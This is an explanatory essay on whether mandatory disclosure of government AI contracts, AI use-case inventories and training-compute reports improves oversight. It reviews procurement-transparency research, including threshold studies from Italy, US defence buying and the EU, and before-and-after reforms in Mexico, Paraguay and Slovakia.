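# Does mandatory disclosure of AI contracts and computing power improve oversight?

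## What is disclosed, to whom, and how it could help oversight

Mandatory disclosure rules require a public body or a company to release facts it could otherwise keep to itself. Governments have long applied such rules to procurement, the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies. *State of the Evidence* (McDevitt, 2022), a review published by the Open Government Partnership, cites an estimate that procurement is worth $13 trillion a year worldwide, with less than 3% of it published openly. More recently, lawmakers have extended the idea to artificial intelligence to learn what governments pay for AI, which AI systems public bodies run, and how much computing power developers use to build their models.

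The usual argument for these rules is that they improve oversight, meaning that people outside a decision (auditors, regulators, legislators, rival bidders, the press) can detect problems and get them corrected. Whether disclosure improves oversight depends on what the record contains, who can see it and what they can do about the problems they find.

### Three kinds of record

The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of new US military awards, devotes one paragraph to an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototype AI for combat and office work. It lists the contract's value as $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 "obligated at time of award". The first figure is the potential value, the most the contract could pay if the buyer used every option. The second is the money the buyer had already committed. A reader who takes the potential value as money already committed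 overstates the commitment a hundredfold. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade news site, pointed out the gap at the time.

The same day's list illustrates several terms used in procurement research. The Navy awarded a $467 million contract for aircraft testing support after a competition that drew one offer. Researchers call this single bidding and often treat it as a sign of corruption risk. Booz Allen Hamilton won up to $96 million of wireless network work through a direct award, a contract that the buyer gives to a chosen supplier without competition. General Dynamics received $60 million through a contract modification, a change to price, scope or deadline after signing. Officials did not say how many companies had made offers for the contract that went to OpenAI.

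An AI use-case inventory is a list, usually public, of the purposes for which a public body uses AI. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) examines the US Department of Homeland Security's entry for a translation tool that immigration officers use in interviews. The entry lists the supplier (Microsoft), the start date (June 2025), the risks and the steps officials take to reduce them. The department also classified the tool as high-impact, the US federal term for AI whose output is the principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people.

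Reports on models and computing power come from companies. The central quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Meta, for example, voluntarily reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that the largest took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Some laws now require reports from frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above a legal compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations in California.

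### The stages of a purchase

Someone who sees only the signed contract misses most of its history. The Open Contracting Data Standard gives each purchase a single identifier, so readers can link its records from planning to final payment, as its sponsor, the Open Contracting Partnership, explains in *How does the OCDS work?*. The UK is a good example because the Procurement Act 2023 provides for a notice at nearly every stage. The table combines *Notice types and sequences*, guidance from the government's procurement site, Find Tender, with the UK Government's *A Complete Guide to New Legislative Requirements under the Procurement Act 2023* (2026).

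| Stage | What the buyer decides | What UK buyers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to buy, and when | A yearly pipeline of coming contracts over £2 million (large buyers only) |
| Call for bids | The terms of the competition, or whether to skip it | A tender notice; before a direct award, a "transparency notice" |
| Award | The winner and the price | An award notice before signing; contract details within 30 days of signing; the redacted contract itself if it exceeds £5 million |
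| Performance | Whether the supplier has delivered | Yearly ratings against three indicators for contracts over £5 million; serious breaches; single payments over £30,000 |
| Modification | Changes to value or length | A change notice in advance |

The first two rows are ex ante transparency, information published before the buyer awards the contract. The rest is ex post transparency, which covers the winner, the price, the contract text and whatever happens afterwards. Suppliers read a call for bids because they might make money from it, so publishing one can attract an extra bidder even if nobody detects wrongdoing. Ex post records mostly depend on someone searching them for a reason to object. The UK award notice is a borderline case. The buyer has already chosen a supplier, but where a standstill period applies it must wait at least eight working days before signing, and a losing bidder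 can challenge the decision during that time.

These disclosure rules have gaps. Most systems require a notice only for contracts above a set value. The UK payment rule applies to each payment separately, so a supplier who receives £20,000 every month never appears in the payment data. The rule also covers only purchases that began on or after 1 April 2026. UK defence and security contracts need no change notice, so a British version of the OpenAI agreement, if let as a defence contract, could be extended by a year without one. The American agreement was extended from June 2026 to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record.

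### Public or confidential

Anyone can read public disclosures, while confidential reports go only to a regulator or other official body. Confidential reporting is the older practice. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how US officials traditionally collected facts about risks from companies for experts to use, and most of the material then stayed scattered in government files.

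A regulator that receives a confidential report has a reason to read it, probably employs someone who can understand it, and may have legal power to act. Companies may also hand over information they could not safely publish, such as security weaknesses. But if the regulator neglects the report, outsiders won't know there was anything to neglect. Anyone can check public records, but no one is responsible for doing so.

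### From record to correction

A disclosure rule produces oversight only if several things happen in turn. An accurate record has to exist, someone has to publish it or send it to the regulator, someone else has to read and understand it, and a person with power has to act. Fung and colleagues call their version of this the "action cycle", in which an organisation discloses information, users change what they do, and the organisation reacts to the users. Lindstedt and Naurin, in *Transparency and Corruption*, apply similar reasoning to corrupt officials, who have little to fear from exposure if nobody is likely to spread the information, process it and punish them.

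Records of government AI already fall short at several of these steps. The OpenAI deal is an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement outside standard federal contracts and grants. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the public spending site USAspending.gov, it found that agencies reported billions of dollars of these agreements in different ways. It could not determine how complete the reporting was. People who search the site may therefore find no record of a deal like OpenAI's.

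Disclosures can also be inaccurate or late. HigherGov's copy gives the OpenAI agreement a potential value of $1,999,999, a hundredth of the announced figure. The two offices may have counted different things, but an outsider cannot tell. Flynn (2025), in *Open Data in Public Procurement Research*, warns researchers to expect missing values, errors and duplicates in published contract data, which generally goes unaudited. The Homeland Security translation tool had been running for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

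Disclosure helps oversight only if someone reads what is disclosed. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson describes a $3.5 million contract that paid OpenAI about 75% more than the famous "$200 million" contract had paid. He found only one human-written discussion of it, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company. Viewing the federal record itself required a government login.

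How well people understand a disclosure depends heavily on its format. Fung and colleagues contrast two American schemes. Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Customers moved toward restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. State rules on disclosing medical errors achieved little, because it took expert judgment to tell an error from bad luck, and most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctor instead. An AI contract looks much more like the medical case.

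### Who might read, and what they could do

In *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, Kosack and Fung (2014) set a modest first condition for success, which is that the information must be salient and accessible to at least one group of users. The groups that might use AI records differ mostly in how much they can do.

Rival bidders know the market and have money at stake. They can submit a better offer or challenge an award, though a firm hoping for the next contract may keep quiet. Auditors can demand the documents behind a published record and recommend changes. Legislators can hold hearings and cut budgets. The US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets the inventory rules, has more direct power. It told agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026. Prosecutors can bring charges.

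Journalists and civic groups can't do any of this themselves, but they can embarrass an agency or pass a complaint to someone with authority. Flynn also lists companies that sell contract data, public buyers who study their own spending, and academics who build corruption indicators as readers of the disclosures. Most of these readers want something other than oversight, but they can still help it if one of them notices a problem.

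Data from Ukraine gives a rough idea of how often spotting a possible problem leads to action. The Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for open procurement data and so has a stake in the result, says volunteer monitors flagged 21,000 tenders there over three years. Buyers revised more than 1,200 of them, and the flags led to 198 sanctions and 59 criminal charges, or about one charge for every 356 flagged tenders. Many of the flagged tenders were presumably innocent or merely sloppy, so not every flag should have led to a charge.

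### An invented example

The numbers here are made up, to show how the links combine. Suppose that a crooked AI contract has a 0.9 chance of appearing, accurately, in a public database. If it appears, the chance that any outsider reads the record is 0.05. A reader recognises the problem half the time, and someone with power then acts with probability 0.3. Each figure is conditional on the step before it, so the chance of catching the misconduct is their product:

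0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.00675, or 0.675%.

Suppose that of 1,000 corrupt contracts, 900 appear in the database, 45 are read, 22 or 23 arouse suspicion, and about seven lead to action. If the government enforced publication perfectly and the other rates stayed the same, this would add less than one case per thousand. If publication stayed at 90% but half of the published contracts were read instead of 5%, about 68 would lead to action, ten times the original number.

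Raising a link's probability from *p* to 1 multiplies the overall probability by 1/*p*, so the weakest link offers the largest gain. The factor is 20 for reading, about 3.3 for action, 2 for recognition and 1.1 for publication. If 14 people each had an independent 0.05 chance of opening the record, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 0.51. In practice readers are not independent, because they concentrate on the same famous contracts. Confidential reporting to a regulator with enough staff is another way to raise the chance that a record is read.

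The arithmetic leaves out deterrence, which may matter more than detection. An official who gains *b* from a crooked award and risks a penalty *F* with probability *p* loses on average only if *pF* is greater than *b*. The penalty must therefore be more than about 148 times the gain if *p* is 0.675%, or about 15 times if *p* is 6.75%. But officials do not know *p*, and if they overestimate it, publication can discourage misconduct even when hardly anyone reads the records, at least until officials learn the actual risk.

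### What studies measure

Researchers can rarely observe this chain directly, because they would need to know about misconduct that nobody caught. Instead, they measure what the databases contain: the number of bidders, the price, the share of contracts with a single bidder, overruns in cost or time, and audit findings. McDevitt reviewed more than 60 pieces of research and judged the evidence largely positive, especially on efficiency, value for money and competition. He found less evidence on corruption, the outcome most closely tied to oversight.

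More bidders may mean only that more suppliers saw the advertisement, which is a real benefit but does not require outsiders to detect or correct anything. The bidders may also be colluding. Lower prices can come from competition or from worse quality, and a price comparison usually does not show which. Single bidding is a warning sign at best, because a corrupt buyer can arrange a second, losing bid, and an honest buyer of something very specialised may find only one company able to supply it.

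Overruns are also hard to interpret. McDevitt reports that in Paraguay the share of contracts with adjustments or amendments fell from 19% in 2013 to 3% in 2016, around the launch of an open contracting portal. Better planning could explain the drop, but so could buyers padding the original price or no longer recording changes. Fung and colleagues distinguish between policies that have effects, because they visibly change what people do, and policies that are effective, because the change serves the policy's purpose. A fall in recorded amendments could show that a policy is effective or only that it has effects.

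Audit findings come closest to measuring oversight, since an outsider has detected a problem. The number of findings is still ambiguous, because it rises both when auditors look harder and when officials behave worse, and it doesn't show whether the problems were fixed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example. In December 2023, GAO auditors reported incomplete and inaccurate data in federal AI inventories, along with other failures to meet AI requirements, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them.

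## Contracts just above and below a publication threshold

Because buyers choose which contracts to advertise, it is hard to tell what effect advertising has. An official who already has a reliable supplier may skip the notice, while one who doesn't know who could do the work may post it widely. The advertised contracts would then turn out differently from the rest even if notices had no effect.

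Researchers can use publication thresholds to estimate the effect of disclosure. If buyers must publish a notice for every contract above $25,000, a $25,500 contract is more likely to have one than a $24,500 contract, but there is little other reason for the two to differ. Economists have used thresholds this way to study Italian public works, American defence purchases and contracts across the European Union.

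### Two ways to use a threshold

A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes for contracts just above and just below the publication threshold. The researcher plots an outcome, such as the number of bids, against contract value, fits one line to the contracts below the threshold and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. Larger contracts may attract more bids anyway, but that appears as a slope, so the researcher attributes only the gap to the rule.

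Compliance is usually patchy. Some buyers post notices they don't have to post, and others use exemptions. The researcher therefore scales the result:

effect of a notice = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share of contracts with a notice

If the rule raises the share of contracts with a notice by 20 percentage points and the average number of bids by 0.4, a notice adds about two bids. This estimate applies only to contracts that buyers advertised because of the rule, not to those they would have advertised anyway or those they did not advertise despite it.

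The comparison is unreliable if buyers can choose which side of the threshold a contract falls on. An official who dislikes notices might trim a $26,000 purchase to $24,900, or split it in two. The contracts just below the threshold would then include an unusual number from officials with a reason to avoid attention. This tends to produce a visible cluster of contracts there, which economists call bunching. The comparison is equally unreliable if a second rule starts at the same value. If contracts above $25,000 also needed a senior manager's signature, researchers could not tell whether the notice or the signature had caused any difference in outcomes.

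A difference-in-differences design needs an event that affects contracts on only one side of the threshold. The researcher measures how contracts on each side changed after the event and subtracts one change from the other. Suppose the share of contracts awarded by open bidding rises from 60% to 70% above the threshold and from 50% to 54% below it. The estimated effect is (70 − 60) − (54 − 50) = 6 percentage points. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between large and small contracts, and anything that affected both equally, such as a recession.

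The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the event, but they can't observe how they would have changed afterwards without it. If another reform reached only the larger contracts at about the same time, the estimate would wrongly include that reform's effects.

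### Notices for Italian public works

Italian law set four levels of publicity for public works auctions (local, regional, national and European), based on the starting value, which was the most the authority would pay. Firms competed by offering a rebate, or percentage discount, on that value. The working paper *Does Publicity Affect Competition?* (Coviello and Mariniello, 2008) uses records of 41,510 such auctions from 2000 to 2005, each worth at least €150,000. Just over half of the buyers were town councils.

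More publicity may not help. Preparing a bid costs money, so a firm that sees a tender in a national newspaper may expect many competitors and decide not to bid. In Coviello and Mariniello's model, a buyer can do best with less than the maximum publicity even when advertising is free.

*Publicity Requirements in Public Procurement* (2014) examines the threshold at which authorities had to advertise in a regional gazette and provincial newspapers. According to the summary in Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker's *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (2026), the wider notice brought in 3.3 more bidders on an average of 36 (about 9%), reduced the price the authorities paid, and had no effect on delays. The published bidder figure replaces the much larger effects reported in the article's 2008 working paper.

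The unusual way these auctions picked a winner may partly explain why there were no extra delays. In an average bid auction, the lowest price generally loses. The authority discards the top and bottom 10% of bids and averages the rest. It then averages the remaining bids that fall below that first average. The lowest bid above this second average wins.

Suppose ten firms offer to build a road for 80, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100 thousand euros. The authority drops the lowest and highest bids, and the remaining eight average 91. The four bids below 91 average 87, so the firm that offered 88, the lowest bid above 87, wins. This excludes the firm that offered 80, which may have misread the plans and might have built a bad road.

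This format also makes the price result harder to interpret, because in theory extra bidders could raise or lower the winning price. Carril and colleagues note that the Italian researchers reproduced their main findings in a small sample of ordinary auctions, where the lowest bid wins.

### The $25,000 rule in American defence buying

Since October 2001, US federal buyers have had to post a notice on a central government website for any contract they expect to exceed $25,000, unless they claim an exemption, for example on national security grounds. For smaller contracts, a paper notice on an office notice board is enough.

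Carril and colleagues studied about 86,000 competitive contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000 that the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, excluding research and development. The contracts covered purchases such as software, medical supplies, furniture and maintenance, and nearly all went to the lowest acceptable quote. The average contract drew 3.5 offers, and one in four drew a single offer.

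The share of contracts with a notice rose from roughly 30% just below the line to 50% just above it, so half of the contracts just above the line had no notice even though the rule supposedly covered them. The number of offers rose by 0.36 at the line. Dividing that by the 0.2 rise in the share of contracts with a notice gives about 1.8 extra offers per notice. The economists' estimate, from a slightly smaller sample, is 2.3. The share of contracts with only one offer fell by 1.9 percentage points at the line, and the same division gives a drop of nearly 10 points for the contracts that buyers advertised because of the rule.

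The newcomers won some of the contracts. Winners of advertised contracts were on average 60% farther from the buying office and 14% less likely to be small businesses, even though one stated aim of the notice rule is to help small businesses.

Price was harder to measure because the records contain only the final award price, which the notice may have changed. If an official expected a contract to cost $26,000 and posted a notice, and competition then cut the price by 6%, the records would show $24,440. The contract would appear to fall below the threshold, and a simple comparison of contracts on either side would put it in the wrong group.

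Carril and colleagues got around this by counting the contracts at each price. They guessed the average price cut, shifted all the advertised contracts back up by that amount, and added the unadvertised ones. They then checked whether the combined count ran smoothly through $25,000, since a wrong guess leaves a bump or a dip there. A cut of about 6% fit best, and they estimated that notices lowered the price of 83% of contracts.

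Contracts with notices performed worse after signing. The economists counted an overrun whenever the government paid more than the award price, and a delay whenever the work ended later than planned. In their main regression table, a notice raised the chance of an overrun by 7.6 percentage points, from an average of about 9%, and the chance of a delay by 5.0 points, from about 10%. (The article's introduction gives 7% and 8%.) The result for delays is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from slightly below zero to about 10 points.

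A typical notice appears to have saved the government a little money, because the lower price more than made up for the larger overruns. Overruns averaged 7.6% of the award price across the whole sample, which would bring a $25,000 contract to $26,900. A contract awarded for 6% less, at $23,500, would need an overrun of about 14.5% to reach the same total, about seven percentage points above the average. The jump in overruns at the threshold, scaled up, is about five points, though this estimate is imprecise.

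The design holds up fairly well. No other relevant rule starts at $25,000. Some bunching occurred, equal to about 12% of the normal number of contracts at the threshold. When Carril and colleagues dropped the contracts closest to $25,000, where bunching would distort the results most, the jump in the share of contracts with overruns shrank from 1.35 percentage points to between 0.9 and 1.1. Overruns still rose in both their best-case and worst-case estimates of the effect of bunching.

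### Why the cheaper bid can cost more

An incomplete contract is one that can't spell out everything the buyer cares about, either because nobody can foresee every situation or because quality is hard to put in writing. An order for heating oil is nearly complete, but an agreement to maintain a building or run a computer network leaves the two sides with many things to settle after signing.

In a hypothetical case, a firm that has worked for a Navy base for years quotes $25,000 for a repair job and would finish it for that amount. A firm from two states away misjudges the job, quotes $23,500, and needs another $3,000 halfway through. If the buyer must accept the lowest adequate quote, the second firm wins and the Navy pays $26,500. Without a public notice, the second firm would not have heard about the job.

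The buyer in this story loses money because the notice attracted a worse firm, which economists call adverse selection. Alternatively, the same firm might do worse work under competition because it had to bid so low that it then cut corners or looked for extra charges, which is a form of moral hazard.

To distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard, Carril and colleagues compared contracts that the same firm had won on either side of the threshold. The effect of a notice on overruns fell from 7.6 percentage points to 2.2, and the effect on delays from 5.0 to −1.3. Neither within-firm effect was distinguishable from zero. Notices still increased the number of offers by about two, but a given firm performed about as well with a notice as without one, which points to adverse selection. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out some moral hazard.

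They then built a model in which a buyer decides whether to post a notice, firms decide whether to bid, and the winner may run over budget. The model separates the firms a buyer would have invited anyway from those that bid only because of a notice. The second group bid about 1% lower and ran over budget by considerably more. In the model, this difference accounts for 77% of the rise in overruns.

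The buyers in the model also care much more about the award price than about later overruns. An expected price cut of 10% makes a buyer 3.7 percentage points more likely to post a notice, while an expected 10% rise in overruns makes them only 0.4 points less likely. Officials who award contracts but don't manage them have little reason to worry about overruns, and procurement officers told the economists that some agencies separate the two jobs.

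These estimates suggest that a single dollar threshold is a poor rule. In the model, the cheapest policy is to advertise nearly all purchases of simple goods but far fewer purchases of complicated services, where the extra overruns cost more than competition saves. Compared with no notices, the existing rule cuts final prices by 0.94%, while a rule adjusted to the complexity of the purchase would cut them by 2.39%. Across all competitive stand-alone defence contracts under $250,000, the improvement would be worth about $104 million a year. The government could adopt such a rule by allowing more exemptions for complicated purchases and none for simple ones.

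For purchases of medium complexity, letting buyers decide whether to publish a notice worked better than requiring notices for every purchase or having no notices at all. For the simplest and most complex purchases, one of those two alternatives worked better than leaving the decision to buyers.

The measure of complexity is somewhat doubtful. Carril and colleagues defined it as the average overrun in each category of purchase, using contracts under $20,000. Fuel oil and surgical dressings score zero, as expected for simple goods. Internet services score 0.44, meaning that the average contract ended up costing 44% more than its award price. But snow removal scores 0.77 and cleaning 0.87, though clearing snow isn't very complicated. A buyer may have asked for more snow removal in a hard winter, or kept the cleaners on for a few more months, and the records would show an overrun in either case.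 To support their reading of overruns, the economists cite earlier work on large IT contracts, where overruns and delays went along with lower ratings from the officials in charge.

### Making European notices easier to read

The Italian and American rules made buyers tell suppliers about work before awarding it. Economists could also study an EU change in who was able to read the records afterwards. Buyers in the EU must publish notices of larger contracts in Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), an online journal. These notices were public but awkward to use in bulk until July 2015, when the EU released the historical ones as files that anyone could download. OpenForum Europe's *how open is eu public procurement data* reproduces the 20 July announcement that they were also on the EU's open data platform. The release disclosed almost nothing new, but it made the notices easier to read.

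Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023), in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare contracts above and below the EU's thresholds before and after the data release. Officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding, in which any firm may compete, but those contracts also became more likely to need costly modifications. Their explanation is that open bidding is rigid, so officials could no longer use what they privately knew about suppliers.

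This is the only one of the three studies in which people other than suppliers seem to matter. The shift to open bidding varied from place to place in a way that fits two explanations, that journalists and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) scrutinised contracts more and that national procurement regulators learned from the data. An earlier draft from 2019 found the increase in open bidding concentrated in countries without the institutions to monitor officials effectively, so outside readers may do the most good where official watchdogs are weak. All of this evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing places rather than from observing officials respond to something a reporter found in the files.

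The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells was less positive about the draft. His *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes* points to the draft's finding that officials also became 38% more likely to choose the winner on price alone. He suspects that officials under scrutiny pick whatever procedure is easiest to defend. Choosing the lowest bid is easy to explain, whereas judging that one firm would do better work may look like favouritism. If he is right, outside readers did change how officials behaved, partly for the worse.

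The 2019 draft also reported lower prices. Sanchez-Graells puts the fall in contract values at about 8%, and the abstract quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can open data improve procurement outcomes?* (2020) states that prices decreased. The published article's abstract makes no claim about prices and concludes that open data promotes competitive bidding but leads to contracts that perform worse. The Open Contracting Partnership's evidence page still lists the 8% fall and a 12% rise in the number of bids, but leaves out the extra contract modifications.

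The 8% figure comes from a draft, and there are other reasons for caution. A contract's value can fall because the buyer got a better price or bought less. Even a real price cut at signing may not last. Acquisition Talk, a blog on government buying, points out that past award data help a firm work out how low it must bid to win, but once the contract is signed the competition is over and the government must pay for any changes.

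The design also has weaknesses. EU procurement rules changed during the same years, making it easier for buyers to negotiate with chosen firms. The draft found that this pushed buyers away from open bidding, so it probably hid part of the effect of the data release. The comparison group is a bigger worry, because the small contracts available for comparison may come from unusually open governments. The Open Contracting Partnership's *A smarter single market* (2026) estimates that only about 60% of EU member states publish any open data on contracts below the thresholds, and much of that data is not machine-readable. Buyers also fill in the TED notices themselves, with many errors and gaps, so a rise in recorded modifications could partly reflect better record-keeping once officials knew that people were downloading the files.

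### Corruption and large contracts

Competition rose in all three settings. The evidence on price is good in Italy and the United States but doubtful for the EU data release. Performance got worse in the US and EU studies but not in the Italian one, where the auction format excluded the lowest bids. Once a notice has brought in more firms, the outcome seems to depend a great deal on how the buyer chooses among them.

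None of the three studies measured corruption. In Italy and the United States, the notices drew responses from suppliers looking for work, so they could have lowered prices there without any oversight. The fall in American contracts that received only one offer is the closest to a measure of corruption risk, but it may only mean that the notices reached more firms.

In the American model, buyers prefer suppliers they already know. They were willing to give up a price cut of about 4.6% to raise a familiar firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Carril and colleagues decline to say whether this is favouritism, noting that the preference could reflect anything from convenience to corruption. Familiar firms also ran over budget less, so some of the preference may be good judgment. The extra modifications in the European draft came mostly from contracts with new suppliers, which supports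 the same interpretation.

A regression discontinuity estimate covers only the contracts that buyers advertised because they had to. An official taking bribes is more likely to claim an exemption or keep the purchase below the threshold, which leaves the contract out of the estimate. In the American sample, half of the contracts just above the threshold had no notice, and these studies can't show whether the worst cases were among them.

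The $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the US military is 5,000 times the largest contract in the American sample, which also excludes research and development. The finding that wide advertising raises the final cost of complicated purchases may not apply to AI systems on that scale. Buyers of larger systems, unlike most buyers in the sample, can score bids on quality as well as price, and American rules make them consider a supplier's past performance, which should keep out some of the firms that bid low and then run over budget. A notice for a large AI contract might therefore do less harm than one for a small maintenance job, but it might also do less good if only a handful of companies could supply the system and all of them already knew about it.

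## Transparency reforms and large contract databases

Threshold studies reveal little about contracts far from the threshold, or about reforms that open a whole country's records at once. To study those, researchers compare large numbers of contracts, either by how much information each notice contained or by whether the purchase came before or after a reform. However, these comparisons lack the closely matched comparison group that threshold studies have.

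### How much a notice tells bidders

In *Lights on the shadows of public procurement*, Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 3.5 million European contracts from 2006 to 2015, taken from the EU's procurement journal, TED, to test whether buyers who published more information had fewer tenders with only one bid. They explained their scoring in an earlier summary, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017).

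The ex ante score covered the call for bids. A buyer earned a point for publishing a call, and more points if the call stated which languages bidders could use, how the buyer would choose the winner, any criteria besides price, the expected length of the contract, and a precise product code. The ex post score covered the award notice: the winner's name, the place of work, subcontracting, the final value, and whether EU funds were involved.

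Each extra item of information published was associated with a fall in single bidding of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect came largely from information in the call for bids. Items published after the award had no significant effect.

The researchers concluded that rival bidders are the effective monitors. A firm that wants the work knows the market, reads the call for bids closely, and can tell when a buyer has written the requirements around a competitor's product. It can then bid anyway or complain. A citizen who reads the award notice months later usually has neither the expertise to spot the problem nor a way to challenge it. Voters seemed to matter too, though less directly. In regions where more survey respondents said they would abandon their preferred party over a corruption scandal, a fuller call for bids was associated with a larger drop in contracts that attracted only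 one bidder.

A simpler possible explanation for most of these results is that fuller notices bring in more firms, as the American notices did, even if nobody is monitoring anyone. The outcome measure also favours ex ante information, because the number of bids on a contract is fixed by the time the buyer publishes an award notice. That notice can only affect later contracts or make an official more careful in advance.

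Conscientious buyers may both write fuller notices and run fairer competitions, in which case the fuller notices would not be what makes the competitions fairer. Correlations between countries can mislead too. Fazekas reports in *Is Sunlight Really the Best Disinfectant?* that the best-governed countries in Europe have the lowest levels of procurement transparency, but this is not good evidence that secrecy improves government.

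The 2017 summary also estimated that if buyers published five more items on average, single bidding would fall by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Contracts with a single bidder cost 7.1% more on average, so overall prices would drop by 0.14% to 0.25%, saving €3.6 to €6.3 billion a year. That assumes a second bidder would remove the whole 7.1% gap, although a job that only one firm can do may be expensive for other reasons. The euro figures also imply total spending of about €2.5 trillion a year, far more than the study examined. The European Commission, quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *Digital procurement, PPDS and multi-speed datafication*, says that only 20% of calls for tenders can be searched in one place.

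### What a single bid can show

Researchers often use single bidding as an indicator of corruption because buyers in many countries record it, and because an official who wants to steer a contract usually has to keep other firms out. Few studies can check such indicators against known corruption. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) made such a check in Italy, using a confidential database of firms and officials under investigation. Negotiated awards, which give officials more discretion than open bidding, were associated with corruption only when something also limited competition. This supports watching for restricted competition, but suggests that a negotiated procedure is a poor warning sign by itself.

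Even a good indicator of corruption can change when corruption does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of contracts are corrupt, and that 60% of the corrupt contracts and 20% of the honest ones draw a single bid. Single-bid contracts then make up 6% + 18% = 24% of the total, and only a quarter of them are corrupt. If fuller notices cut the single-bid rate among honest contracts from 20% to 15%, the total falls to 6% + 13.5% = 19.5%, though corruption has not changed. A reform could therefore appear to have reduced corruption when it had only led honest buyers to advertise better.

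### Three national reforms

*Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (Adam, Fazekas and Tóth, 2020) compared contracts before and after transparency reforms in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia. Mexico and Paraguay launched new portals and converted their procurement data to the Open Contracting Data Standard. Slovakia went further, with a law that required public bodies to put almost all contracts online and made a contract invalid unless the buyer published it within three months of signing.

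Governments buy different things each year, so the economists could not just compare averages. If a ministry mends roads one year and builds motorways the next, the number of bidders will change whatever the disclosure rules are. They therefore used coarsened exact matching, which sorts contracts into narrow groups by month, type of buyer, product, size and procedure. One group might contain office furniture that ministries bought in May through open bidding, in the smallest fifth of contracts by value. The economists kept only groups with contracts from both before and after the reform, which left about 14,000 of 26,000 contracts in Paraguay. They then used regressions to estimate the before-and-after difference in the remaining contracts.

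Matching removes differences that appear in the records, but not the effect of an event that influenced every contract after a certain date, such as an election, because there are no unaffected contracts to compare with.

| | Mexico | Paraguay | Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | New portal and data format, November 2017 | New portal and data format, April 2015 | Mandatory online contracts, January 2011 |
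| Period compared | Three months each side | One year each side | One year each side |
| Single bidding, or nearest measure | Up 4 to 9 points | Tenders with no losing bidder up from 48% to 50% (weak evidence) | No clear change in the broad sample, down 19 points in the narrow one |
| What else changed | Run-up to a presidential election | Online complaints system, access-to-information laws, local elections | New government, new procurement law, heavy staff turnover |

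Adam and colleagues found no policy-relevant short-term impact, by which they meant that no effect was at once statistically significant, large enough to matter, and consistent across different samples and indicators. The study's funders included the Open Contracting Partnership and other organisations that promote these reforms, so there is little reason to suspect them of pushing for a negative result.

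The finding that single bidding rose in Mexico is fragile. The number of bids was missing for about 80% of contracts, and when the economists excluded contracts without a product code, the rise was no longer significant. The average number of bids also went up. The study's text gives an increase of 4.2 bids per contract when direct awards are left out, while its appendix gives about 1.6. The study suggests that both measures may have risen because tenders that were already competitive drew more bidders while other buyers moved toward single bidding to avoid scrutiny. The coming election could also have led officials to rush some purchases and block others.

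Mexico's records show another problem with counting bids. About 68% of contracts were direct awards, and a Mexican rule requires at least three quotes for the larger direct awards. A contract that never went out to open competition can therefore appear in the data with three bids.

In Paraguay, buyers had to publish the winner but not the losing bidders, so a tender with five bids could look like a tender with one. The change from 48% to 50% was barely distinguishable from chance, and it has the opposite sign in the appendix. The increase of about four percentage points in the share of contracts going to previous winners was more robust. Bidders also got eight more days on average to prepare their offers. Officials told the researchers that this may have been due to the new online complaints system, which made it easier for bidders to object to short deadlines.

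Averages can miss rare but important cases of oversight. According to people the researchers interviewed, Paraguay's new data helped expose overpriced purchases, and the education minister had to resign. The procurement agency then adopted new cost-estimation rules in 2016. Those rules might also explain some of the fall in contract amendments that McDevitt reported.

The 19-point fall in Slovakia comes from a sample of only 256 contracts. That sample excludes purchases below €30,000 and buyers that appeared in the data only after the reform, in case newly regulated purchases distorted the comparison. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from a fall of about 3 points to a fall of about 36. In the broader sample, the estimated fall was 4.6 points, with an interval from a fall of about 15 to a rise of 6.

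Another Slovak reform could have produced much of the change. In April 2011, three months after the publication law took effect, the government rewrote its procurement rules. Buyers using the restricted procedure, in which only invited firms can bid, had to invite at least ten firms instead of five. The new rules also required electronic auctions for the largest contracts and made buyers justify every condition they set for bidders. The government that took office in 2010 had also replaced hundreds of officials, which could have brought in more bids as well.

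The absence of a clear effect is not strong evidence that there was none. The European estimate implies that five more items of information would cut single bidding by 2 to 3.5 points, an improvement the Slovak study could not have detected because its interval was more than 20 points wide. All three countries also already published a good deal, so they had less to gain. In Italy, Frigo and Mocetti (2025), in *The effects of digitalization on the functioning of the public sector*, found that electronic procurement helped most in local authorities that had been opaque and in those with better-qualified staff.

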